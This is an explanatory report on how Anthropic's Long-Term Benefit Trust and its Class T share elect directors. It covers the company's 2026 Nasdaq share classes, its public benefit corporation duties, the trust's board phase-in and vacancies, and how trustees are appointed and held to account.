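# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Class T Stock: How Far the Company Has Bound Itself

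## What Anthropic set out to bind, and the legal tools it used

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the chatbot Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with the stated aim of developing advanced AI responsibly and for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and issued it a special class of stock, Class T. The stock has almost no economic value, but it carries the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, at first one and eventually a majority, so that investors alone cannot steer the company away from its mission. Anthropic rewrote the rules when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so rules from 2023 may no longer apply.

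### Promises and bindings

In this report, a safeguard is a technical or policy limit on what customers may use Anthropic's models for, or on how the company develops and releases them. Anthropic sets such limits itself, as in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the capabilities of its models to the protections they require. A company that can adopt a rule like this can also repeal it, and is tempted to when the rule hurts its business, such as when a rival is about to release a stronger model or a large customer will sign only if a restriction is dropped. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). It also plans to spend $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026),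 and spending on that scale would make it harder to hold back a profitable model.

One way to commit a company is to make a public promise. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, pledged that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The pledge gives nobody a right to stop him or a successor from changing course. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the motto had no legal force, and critics have accused Google of abandoning it.

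A person or company binds itself by giving another party a power that it cannot simply take back. For example, a man who wants to save for a house but spends whatever he can reach could, instead of only resolving to leave his savings alone, move them to an account that requires both his signature and his sister's for withdrawals. This will stop him from spending the savings on a new car only if the bank won't remove his sister's name at his request alone and she is willing to refuse him, which she may not be if she owes him money or dislikes quarrels. He can also still spend his wages before they reach the account. Anthropic's trust could fail in the same ways: stockholders might be able to take the power back, the trustees might favor the company that first chose them, or their power over board seats might not let them control the decision that matters.

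*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains why the founders wanted to bind the company. The founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, while the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet limit the companies developing it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman are interested parties because they designed and drafted the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel.

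In 2023, Anthropic justified the trust in economic terms. An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on someone who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company through which to bargain. Ordinary corporate governance therefore serves the public less well as externalities grow, and Anthropic thought that AI might produce externalities of unprecedented size, including national security risks, economic disruption and enormous gains in health.

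Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves with rare, extreme cases and to leave daily decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone. The trust could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when a rival might reach the market first.

Anthropic holds that safety research depends on building the most advanced models, that commercial success pays for those models, and that it can push rivals toward better conduct only while it remains a viable competitor. If so, there is a safety argument against almost any safeguard that would reduce its market share, and a board could loosen one in good faith. This makes the trust's task harder, because it has to check directors who sincerely believe that staying ahead of competitors is safer, as well as those acting out of greed.

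### How a Delaware company is governed

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Stockholders of a Delaware company elect its board of directors and can remove them. The board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive and other senior officers, who hire and manage everyone else. Stockholders therefore influence decisions such as whether to release a model through their choice of directors, not by instructing the chief executive.

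By default, these arrangements push directors to serve stockholders' financial interests. Stockholders elect directors and can sue them for breach of their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of care and loyalty. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so directors gain when the price rises. Lawyers dispute how far the directors of an ordinary company may favour customers or the public over stockholders. Anthropic took no side in that debate, noting only that every important mechanism of accountability pushes directors towards stockholders' interests.

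Anthropic put the trust's power over board seats in its certificate of incorporation, or Charter, because neither a chief executive nor a board acting alone can change that document. The Charter, which the company files with the state, sets out its classes of stock and their rights, and it overrides the board's own decisions. Directors and managers can change their own policies at their next meeting, but a Charter amendment ordinarily needs a proposal from the board and then a vote of the stockholders. Directors and stockholders who agree can still amend the Charter, so the terms of amendment matter as much as the rights it grants.

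The Charter can also divide the stock into classes, and money and votes need not go together. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, while the public holds shares with one. The New York Times Company has two classes that elect separate parts of the board: the Class B stock, most of which the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds, elects about 70 per cent of the directors, and the publicly traded Class A stock elects the rest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces Anthropic's design to both sorts of precedent. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which an American company registers its shares for public sale, the company set out five classes of common stock for the period after the listing:

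| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the authorised seats | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of the total on general stockholder matters | None |
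| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Class T and Class F carry the most power over the board and no claim on profits. The trustees, who control Class T, should gain nothing from a higher share price. But each of the seven co-founders, who hold Class F, also had more than 240 million Class A shares on 30 September 2026, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

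### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must consider more than stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic says it must balance those interests with the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the specific public benefit stated in its Charter. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term.

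The wording is broad. It commits the company to developing advanced AI and to doing so responsibly, but it contains no safeguards, tests that a model must pass or rules about release. A board could cite this purpose to justify holding a model back for six months of further tests, or releasing it at once to keep a more careless rival from setting the pace.

The public benefit form is useful to directors who want to be careful. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, on Gadinis's reading, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public square. A public benefit charter is meant to spare directors that dilemma. According to NDTV Profit's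 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its registration statement that it may use this freedom, delaying or abandoning opportunities because of its purpose even at a cost to near-term shareholder value. Anyone who bought shares after that warning has a weaker complaint if the company does so.

The form gives much less to an outsider who wants to compel a reluctant board. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" a PBC's directors to balance the three interests; on the S-1's cover it wrote that the company is "required to" balance them. Both descriptions can be right, because directors must consider all three interests but largely decide for themselves how much weight each gets. As the 2023 account acknowledged, the form makes directors accountable only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic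 has recklessly dropped a safeguard cannot ask a court to make the board balance the interests differently. A stockholder can in principle bring such a suit, but would have to persuade a judge that the directors wrongly weighed interests that have no common measure.

Outside experts made the same point about the listed company, telling Ortutay that the mechanisms in the filing leave Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), contrasts the term "Company Purpose", which appears 42 times in the preliminary prospectus, with Anthropic's admission there that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve" it. The admission proves little by itself, since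 companies disclaim nearly everything in a prospectus. Anthropic's freedom to define success is the more serious weakness, because it would remain even if the company had given that assurance.

Anthropic responded in 2023 by changing who holds the stockholders' rights over directors. It gave stock with the power to elect directors to a trust that has the same purpose as the company and no stake in its profits, which it called "a different kind of stockholder". A director elected by the trust keeps the latitude that the PBC form allows and has a reason to use it. But the arrangement puts no safeguard into the Charter. It affects who oversees the company, and so bears only indirectly on the Responsible Scaling Policy or any decision to release a model.

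Anthropic also did not bind itself completely. It called the trust an experiment and said people rarely get such a design right on the first try. It let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, which makes it possible to correct mistakes in the design.

### From the founding to the listing

The dates matter because the 2023 structure and the 2026 structure distribute power differently.

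- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah founded Anthropic. The documents for its Series A funding round, in the same year, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was to elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic used the interval to have lawyers attack and improve the design.
- 2023: At the close of the Series C funding round Anthropic amended its Charter to create the Class T stock, which only the trust could hold.
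- 1 June 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.
- 18 August 2026: Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the company was preparing stock with extra votes for its co-founders, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. They relied on two people familiar with the matter.
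- 26 October 2026: Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly, with the co-founders' share of the general vote at 50.1 per cent.
- 18 November 2026: The SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 in its updated prospectus.
- 19 November 2026: Trading began on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the day at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

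On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. It sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including all 147 million that the underwriters had an option to buy. The sale raised about $93.5 billion before costs, of which about $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing stockholders who sold. Advanced Micro Devices, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners bought a further $26.0 billion of Class N stock at the same price in a private placement. More than a fifth of the total therefore bought stock with no general vote. The Class A shares, old and new together, carry 49.9 per cent of that vote. Under the plan in the October S-1, Anthropic would issue the Class F share immediately before the offering closed and authorise the Class E stock on completion, so the 2026 structure dates from the closing.

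## How the Class T share elects directors

Only the trust holds Class T stock, so no investor can outvote it for the board seats that stock controls, however many shares the investor buys.

### What the share can do

Under the 2023 structure, the trustees held a small number of Class T shares with limited economic rights. Since the listing, the trust has held a single share with no economic rights, according to Financial Express. The number of shares does not affect the trust's power, because the Charter gives the right to elect directors to the class as a whole.

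The trustees cannot split one share between candidates, so they have to decide together on a candidate, and the trust then casts its whole vote for that person. A minority of trustees cannot elect a director on its own, though a minority of ordinary stockholders sometimes can.

Before the listing, it was less certain that the trustees alone controlled this vote. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the governance of AI companies on his site AI Lab Watch, obtained the Charter from the state of Delaware and published a reading of it, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One reader commented that the Charter seemed to allow the Class T shares to come under the Voting Agreement, a contract in which stockholders agree on how they will vote. If they did, somebody else might have had a say in how the trust voted. The comment left this unresolved, and contracts of this kind usually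 end when a company lists.

Ordinary stockholders and Founder LLC elect the directors that Class T does not, and Founder LLC can decide those elections with its 50.1 per cent.

The trust can also remove the directors it elects. Under Delaware's default rule, when a charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, meaning without showing misconduct or something similar. So unless Anthropic's Charter provides otherwise, a trustee who thinks a director has become too deferential to management can propose a replacement on that ground alone.

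The trust may later find it harder to replace directors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms, once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed. Delaware law allows directors on such a board to be removed only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If the staggered terms apply to the Class T seats and Anthropic's Charter makes no exception for them, the trust might have to wait up to three years to replace a director whose performance it considered poor. The change would come just when the founders' departure had left the trust with the most influence over board elections.

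Class T generally carries no vote on other stockholder matters, including the election of directors to the remaining seats and proposals from stockholders. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit points out. Only the board can, so the trust would need a majority of directors to agree with it. The trust also cannot give orders to the directors it elects, who owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders and can lawfully disagree with the trustees.

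The 2023 Charter required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Neither arrangement lets the trustees block a decision, but advance notice gives them time to talk to directors, or replace them, before the board votes.

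### The phase-in of 2023

Under the 2023 structure, the trust would gain a majority of Anthropic's five-member board in stages, electing one director, then two, then three. The other two seats belonged to the investors, who gained theirs at the Series C round, and to the holders of voting common stock.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. It wanted to be able to correct an experimental design, and it thought a young company works best with simple governance and few parties to consult. Checks on the company would matter more as it grew and affected more people, so Anthropic tied the trust's power to both time and fundraising.

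The comments on Stein-Perlman's post quote the clause that set the last step, which the Charter called the "Final Phase-In Date". The trust's right to a third seat would begin on the earlier of two dates:

- 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total

The first date is about four years after the Series C round closed, which fits Anthropic's public promise that the trust would elect a majority "within 4 years" in any event. The Charter's own deadline was four months before September 2027, the date some readers have inferred because Anthropic published the promise in September 2023.

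Anthropic raised the money much faster than that. On Stein-Perlman's reading, the trust had two of the five seats from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The board's finding would then date from about March 2024, eight months before November. That date is plausible, because Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, published that May, reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year, mostly from Amazon and Google.

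The eight months began when the board made its finding, not when the money arrived, so the board could have delayed the trust's majority, but not beyond May 2027. The trust gained the right to a majority two and a half years before that deadline. The investors whose money brought it forward were among those whose influence the trust was meant to limit.

Electing a majority of the board did not guarantee the trust control of every decision. Between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a clause to the Charter covering matters listed in a contract with investors, the Investors' Rights Agreement. On those matters, the board might need either the vote of the investors' own director or the votes of 61 per cent of the directors in office. Three directors out of five make only 60 per cent, so the trust's three could not act on those matters without one of the other two. Four out of seven,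 at 57 per cent, would also fall short. The Charter alone does not show which matters the contract listed. The clause was to last only as long as the investors had the right to elect a director, and it belongs to the structure before the listing.

### Who took the seats

The trust was slow to use its power. Vox reported in 2023 that the trust would elect a fifth director that autumn, as Stein-Perlman noted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic did not announce the trust's first choice until May 2024, when it named Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent. Stein-Perlman found no public explanation of the delay or of how the trust had selected Kreps.

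The trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024. A month earlier, Stein-Perlman had pointed out that it had not replaced Luke Muehlhauser, a director who had left. The trust's next announced choice, in late May 2025, was Reed Hastings, the co-founder and chairman of Netflix, who had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, said it chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity.

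Chris Liddell, a former executive of Microsoft and General Motors who served in the first Trump administration, joined the board on 13 February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on 14 April. Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Narasimhan and that trust-appointed directors then made up a majority of the board. Kreps stepped down on 22 May.

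| Date | Seats the trust had the right to fill | Directors announced as the trust's |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| Late May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps, Hastings |
| 14 April 2026 | 4 of 7 (inferred from Anthropic's statement) | Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and one whom Anthropic did not identify |
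| 22 May 2026 | 4 of 7 (inferred) | Hastings, Narasimhan and the unidentified director |

About 17 months therefore passed between when the trust could have elected a majority of the board and when Anthropic said it had done so. The delay does not show that anyone obstructed the trust, since good directors are hard to find and the trustees may have preferred a vacancy to a poor choice. But during those months the board made Anthropic's decisions without the trust-elected majority that the 2023 design provided for.

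The trust's known choices, Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, have all run large companies, and none made a career in AI safety. Narasimhan has the experience closest to holding back a risky product, since he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Stein-Perlman wrote that it would be "maybe quite concerning" if the trust's own two AI safety experts had left without similar replacements while the trust put people from outside the field on the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly complained that the trust itself looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The case for the trust's choices is that a director has to be able to question a chief executive and read a budget, and can hire experts to explain the models.

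### Which directors count as the trust's

Anthropic's statement of 14 April is hard to match to the directors' names. The board then had seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with three of them, Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Three is not a majority of seven, so Anthropic must have been counting a fourth.

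Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first thought the fourth director was Liddell. The February announcement of Liddell's appointment had not mentioned the trust, although the announcements for Kreps and Hastings had, so this would mean Anthropic had left out that detail. After an exchange with Stein-Perlman, Kingston decided that Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

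The number of seats on the older board supports his second answer. Under the Charter that Stein-Perlman read, only two of the five seats belonged to other stockholders. Without Liddell and Narasimhan, the April 2026 list gives five directors for the months after Hastings joined: the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. If Anthropic had kept the five-seat plan until then, either an Amodei or Razavi held a seat that the trust had the right to fill. Razavi, a venture investor, most plausibly held the investors' seat, and Dario Amodei the common stockholders' seat. That would leave his sister Daniela in the trust's third seat. The trustees may have voted for her, or she may have joined the board before the phase-in and stayed because they did not replace her.

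If Liddell was the fourth director, the trust's majority in April consisted of four outsiders. If Daniela Amodei was, the majority depended on a co-founder who runs the company day to day and, unlike the trustees, has a very large stake in the share price. She could not independently check a management team she belongs to, though her record as a founder of a company devoted to safety gives some reason to expect that she would vote for caution.

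Kreps's departure left six directors, three of whom were the trust's on either count. Kingston saw no timetable for replacing him. He also noticed that Anthropic still described the trust's power to elect a majority in the future tense, a year and a half after the Charter had granted it. Anthropic had kept the letter of its promise, since by its own count the trust had elected a majority within four years. The promise did not require the trust to keep that majority, and for some time after May 2026 the trust did not have one.

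### The seven-seat board of the listing

The S-1 counts the trust's majority in authorised board seats, including empty ones. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that the trust has the right to a majority while the directors it has chosen are a minority of those serving.

The board has seven seats, and reports of the filing differ on how many the trust controls. Reuters gave it a majority, which means four. Ortutay, of the Associated Press, described weaker control, with the trust filling three seats freely and nominating a seventh director. It cannot appoint or remove that director without the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

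The two accounts fit together if the seventh seat is formally a Class T seat with an extra condition attached. Reuters would then be right about the number of seats, and Ortutay about how much control comes with them. The filing's wording leaves room for such an exception. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes it as saying that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", and lawyers rarely write "generally" unless a qualification follows. This reading is an inference from two news reports and the word "generally", and the Charter's clause on the seat could overturn it, but it fits the evidence best. If it is right, the trust has sole control of three of the seven seats.

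The founders are in a similar position. Through Founder LLC they can decide who fills three seats, but they cannot nominate the seventh director. Each side needs someone in that seat whom the other will tolerate. Similarly, boards of private companies often include an independent director whom founders and investors choose together, because a person acceptable to both can settle disputes without either side taking over the company. Such a seventh director would also make it harder for a few trustees with mistaken ideas to take control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

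The objection is that Anthropic promised something else in 2023, when it said that the trust would elect a majority of the board and gave no sign that a board committee would have to agree to the deciding member. The trust was meant to choose directors who did not owe their seats to management or investors. If Ortutay's account is right, the director most likely to cast the deciding vote owes the seat partly to a committee that includes the company's president. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

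### Why Anthropic is a "controlled company"

Most companies on Nasdaq could not put their president on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic can, because of the trust.

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Public investors in a controlled company cannot replace the board, so Nasdaq relaxes some of the rules meant to make directors answerable to them. Reuters traced Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over a majority of the board rather than to Founder LLC's 50.1 per cent. That supports the view that all four seats formally belong to the trust, since three of seven seats would not amount to control.

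A controlled company can do without three things that other Nasdaq companies must have:

- a board on which most directors are independent
- a committee made up only of independent directors to set executives' pay
- the selection of new directors by independent directors alone

The audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must be independent in any case. Anthropic expects to use only the exemption for nominations. According to Financial Express, the amended prospectus described a board with a majority of independent directors, and audit and compensation committees with only independent directors. An expectation in a prospectus does not bind the company permanently, so Anthropic could use the other exemptions later if it remained a controlled company.

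Broadly, Nasdaq counts a director as independent if he or she does not work for the company and has no relationship with it that would interfere with his or her judgement. Who elected the director does not matter. Founder LLC could fill all three of its seats with independent directors, and the trust could in principle elect someone who was not independent. The statement that most of Anthropic's directors are independent therefore does not mean that the trust elected most of them.

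Nasdaq grants the exemption because the trust is so powerful, but Anthropic has used it to put its president on the committee that, in Ortutay's account, limits the trust's choice of the seventh director. Without the exemption, only independent directors could choose nominees, so the president could not take part.

### A board split over a safeguard

Suppose Anthropic's policy requires six weeks of outside testing before it releases a new model, and management wants to release one after two weeks. The three directors whom the trust chooses freely want to keep the six-week requirement. The other three, including Daniela Amodei, want to release the model early.

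If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three against three. A tied motion normally fails, so the result depends on which side needs a motion to pass. If changing the policy requires the board's approval, management lacks the fourth vote it needs, and the six-week period stays in place. If management can change the policy on its own, the trust's directors need a fourth vote to stop it, and without one management releases the model after two weeks.

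A casting vote would change this. The March 2025 Charter gave the chief executive a second vote when the board was tied, except on matters in which he had a conflict of interest. If the 2026 Charter kept that clause, Dario Amodei would break the tie, and the three who wanted to release would win whatever the wording of the motion. The founders' side would then have little reason to hurry when the trust nominated a seventh director, because it would win ties for as long as the seat stayed empty. If the 2026 Charter dropped the clause, a vacancy favours whichever side is content to leave things as they are.

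Now suppose the seventh director is in place and votes for release, which passes four to three. The trust gains nothing by replacing its own three directors, who already agree with it. It has to replace the seventh, and whether it can depends on which account of that seat is correct.

If the trust has full control of the seat, it can act quickly. Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust could remove the seventh director, which would leave the board tied, and elect a successor the same day. The successor would have to decide independently, but the trustees could pick someone whose views on testing they already knew.

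According to Ortutay, the trust would first have to persuade the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei has one vote there, so the trust's directors could outvote her in a single meeting if they hold most of the committee's seats. Otherwise, the seventh director stays and the decision to release stands.

Either way, the trustees would need to know about the dispute before the vote. Their right to notice covered certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, and a change from six weeks to two for one model might not qualify. They would also need a candidate ready, because a board can approve a release in an afternoon and the trust took ten months to announce a director for its second seat. Unless the trustees had prepared for the dispute, their new director would probably join too late for this decision.

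The trust has the most power over its own three seats. Suppose the seventh director wants to keep the six weeks, but one of the trust's three directors begins to waver. The trustees can replace the wavering director without asking the committee, Founder LLC or anyone else, and that director knows it. Nobody has the same power over the seventh director, whom, on Ortutay's account, neither the trust nor the founders could remove alone. In a close vote, the seventh director would have the most influence on the board and the least reason to fear losing the seat.

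## Who the trustees are, and who can hold them to their duties

The Class T share protects a safeguard only if the trustees use it well. They can replace a director within a day, but they can also overlook a dispute, leave a seat empty for a year or pick a director who agrees with everything the chief executive proposes. Their duties come from the Trust Agreement, the contract that creates the trust. The kind of trust Anthropic chose makes those duties harder than usual to enforce.

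### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, one person looks after property for another. Suppose a woman leaves $200,000 with her brother, as trustee, to pay for her daughter's education. The daughter, who is the beneficiary, can sue her uncle if he spends the money on a boat, and she has good reason to watch him because the money is meant for her.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Morley and colleagues describe as one that trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The trustees look after the Class T share and must use it to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests that a public benefit corporation has to weigh, including its stockholders' financial interests.

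An ordinary private trust would have suited Anthropic badly because it needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify. Anthropic wanted the trustees to look after humanity in the long term, and humanity is too large and indefinite a group to qualify. If Anthropic had named a smaller group, such as its users, the trustees would have had to put that group first.

English and American judges long refused to uphold most purpose trusts, which serve a purpose instead of people, because nobody could sue to enforce the trustees' duties. They made an exception for charities because a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue a charity's trustees on the public's behalf. Delaware now permits purpose trusts that are not charities, and its statute lets the trust agreement specify who may enforce the trust. Anthropic's lawyers relied on this statute.

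If the trust were charitable, it would be clear who could sue to enforce the trustees' duties. But a court would probably not have accepted its purpose as charitable, because a charity must serve only the public and Anthropic's trustees must also consider the stockholders' financial interests. A charitable trust would also have given a state official a say in Anthropic's governance. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit and had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in 2025.

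Besides the trustees who vote, the trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution. Its narrow powers are meant to ensure that Delaware's courts have jurisdiction and Delaware law applies, so it does not supervise the others.

### How the trustees choose, pay and replace one another

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. Before doing so, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, according to Morley and colleagues, who compare the method to how a nonprofit hospital fills its board.

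The company has no veto under this rule, but it probably has a good deal of influence. Four trustees choosing a fifth will seldom pick someone the chief executive strongly opposes, since the new trustee will need his cooperation. The founders also seem to talk to candidates themselves. Anthropic reported that Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, said when he joined that conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had shown him that the company took the challenges seriously.

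Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues re-evaluate them often. The trustees can drop an idle colleague without proving wrongdoing, but they can drop a troublesome one just as easily. If a renewal counts as an appointment, the chief executive can also comment on each trustee every year. Federal Reserve governors, by contrast, have 14-year terms so that politicians cannot easily punish them for an unpopular decision. A trustee who has just blocked a profitable release would benefit from similar protection.

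In July 2026 Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The announcement did not include the amount they are paid.

A bar on equity does not stop a trustee from hoping for a job at Anthropic, however. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026, when he was planning to return to Stanford University that summer. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. This does not show that he performed badly as a trustee, but someone discussing a senior post with a company cannot easily oppose its chief executive. American law makes senior members of an audit team wait a year before they take a top financial post at the company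 they audited. Either the trust has no comparable rule or somebody waived it for Cuéllar.

Anthropic restated some of the 2023 rules in 2026 and changed others:

| Rule | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trustees | Five | Five intended, four in office on 21 October |
| Choice of new trustees | Sitting trustees elect them after consulting the company | The same |
| Term | One year | Not restated in the January or July announcements |
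| Financial interest | Arrangements to "insulate" trustees from any | No equity and no share of profits |
| Class T stock | A few shares | One share, which the trustees cannot sell |

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the Charter, reports that the number of Class T shares fell from 1,000 to one in September 2026, before the listing. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a HeadTopics news report on the prospectus, says the share cannot be sold. The ban matters because a share that elects directors at a company this large would be worth a great deal to a buyer, even with no right to dividends.

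On 7 October 2026, loops wrote that the Trust Agreement might contain other conditions on who could become a trustee. The agreement was still unpublished then, and the trust had no obligation to make public filings. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque.

### What the trustees can find out

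Under a separate agreement with the company, the trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. In the dispute over cutting a model's outside testing from six weeks to two, they could ask for the test results so far and for money to hire an expert to read them.

The trustees' right to advance notice probably would not alert them to a shorter testing period. The examples loops gives of what the right covers are transfers of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. The trustees would probably learn of a shorter testing period only from one of the directors they elected, or by regularly asking management about changes to testing.

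The company can also refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The customer exception is usually sensible, since a hospital that uses Claude would not want the trustees reading its records. But a large customer might sign only if Anthropic drops a restriction on what its models may do. The trustees could see from the contract which safeguard was at stake, but the contract might itself count as confidential customer information. How much they learned could then depend on how broadly Anthropic's lawyers read the exception.

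### From five trustees to four

Of the founding five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, is still a trustee. He has chaired the trust from the start. The other four were:

- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government on defence and other subjects
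- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Zach Robinson, then interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed projects in the effective altruism movement

Matheny left first, to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano followed when he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The trust did not replace either of them until Fontaine joined in 2025.

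| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names the first trustees | Shah, Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Shah, Bahl, Christiano, Robinson | 1 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | 2 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Fontaine | 1 |
| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins, Bahl and Robinson leave | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 2 |
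| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke | 1 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 2 |
| October 2026 | Stubbs joins | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs | 1 |

The trust therefore went almost three years, from December 2023 to at least October 2026, without the five members Anthropic designed it to have. In the month before the listing it had four members, two of whom had joined since July.

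The vacancies gave a few trustees a lot of power. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when the trust chose Jay Kreps as a director in May 2024 and when it chose Reed Hastings a year later. If the Trust Agreement lets a simple majority decide, two people could have settled each choice. Four trustees might instead split evenly over a director, and unless the agreement has a way to break ties, the seat would stay as it was.

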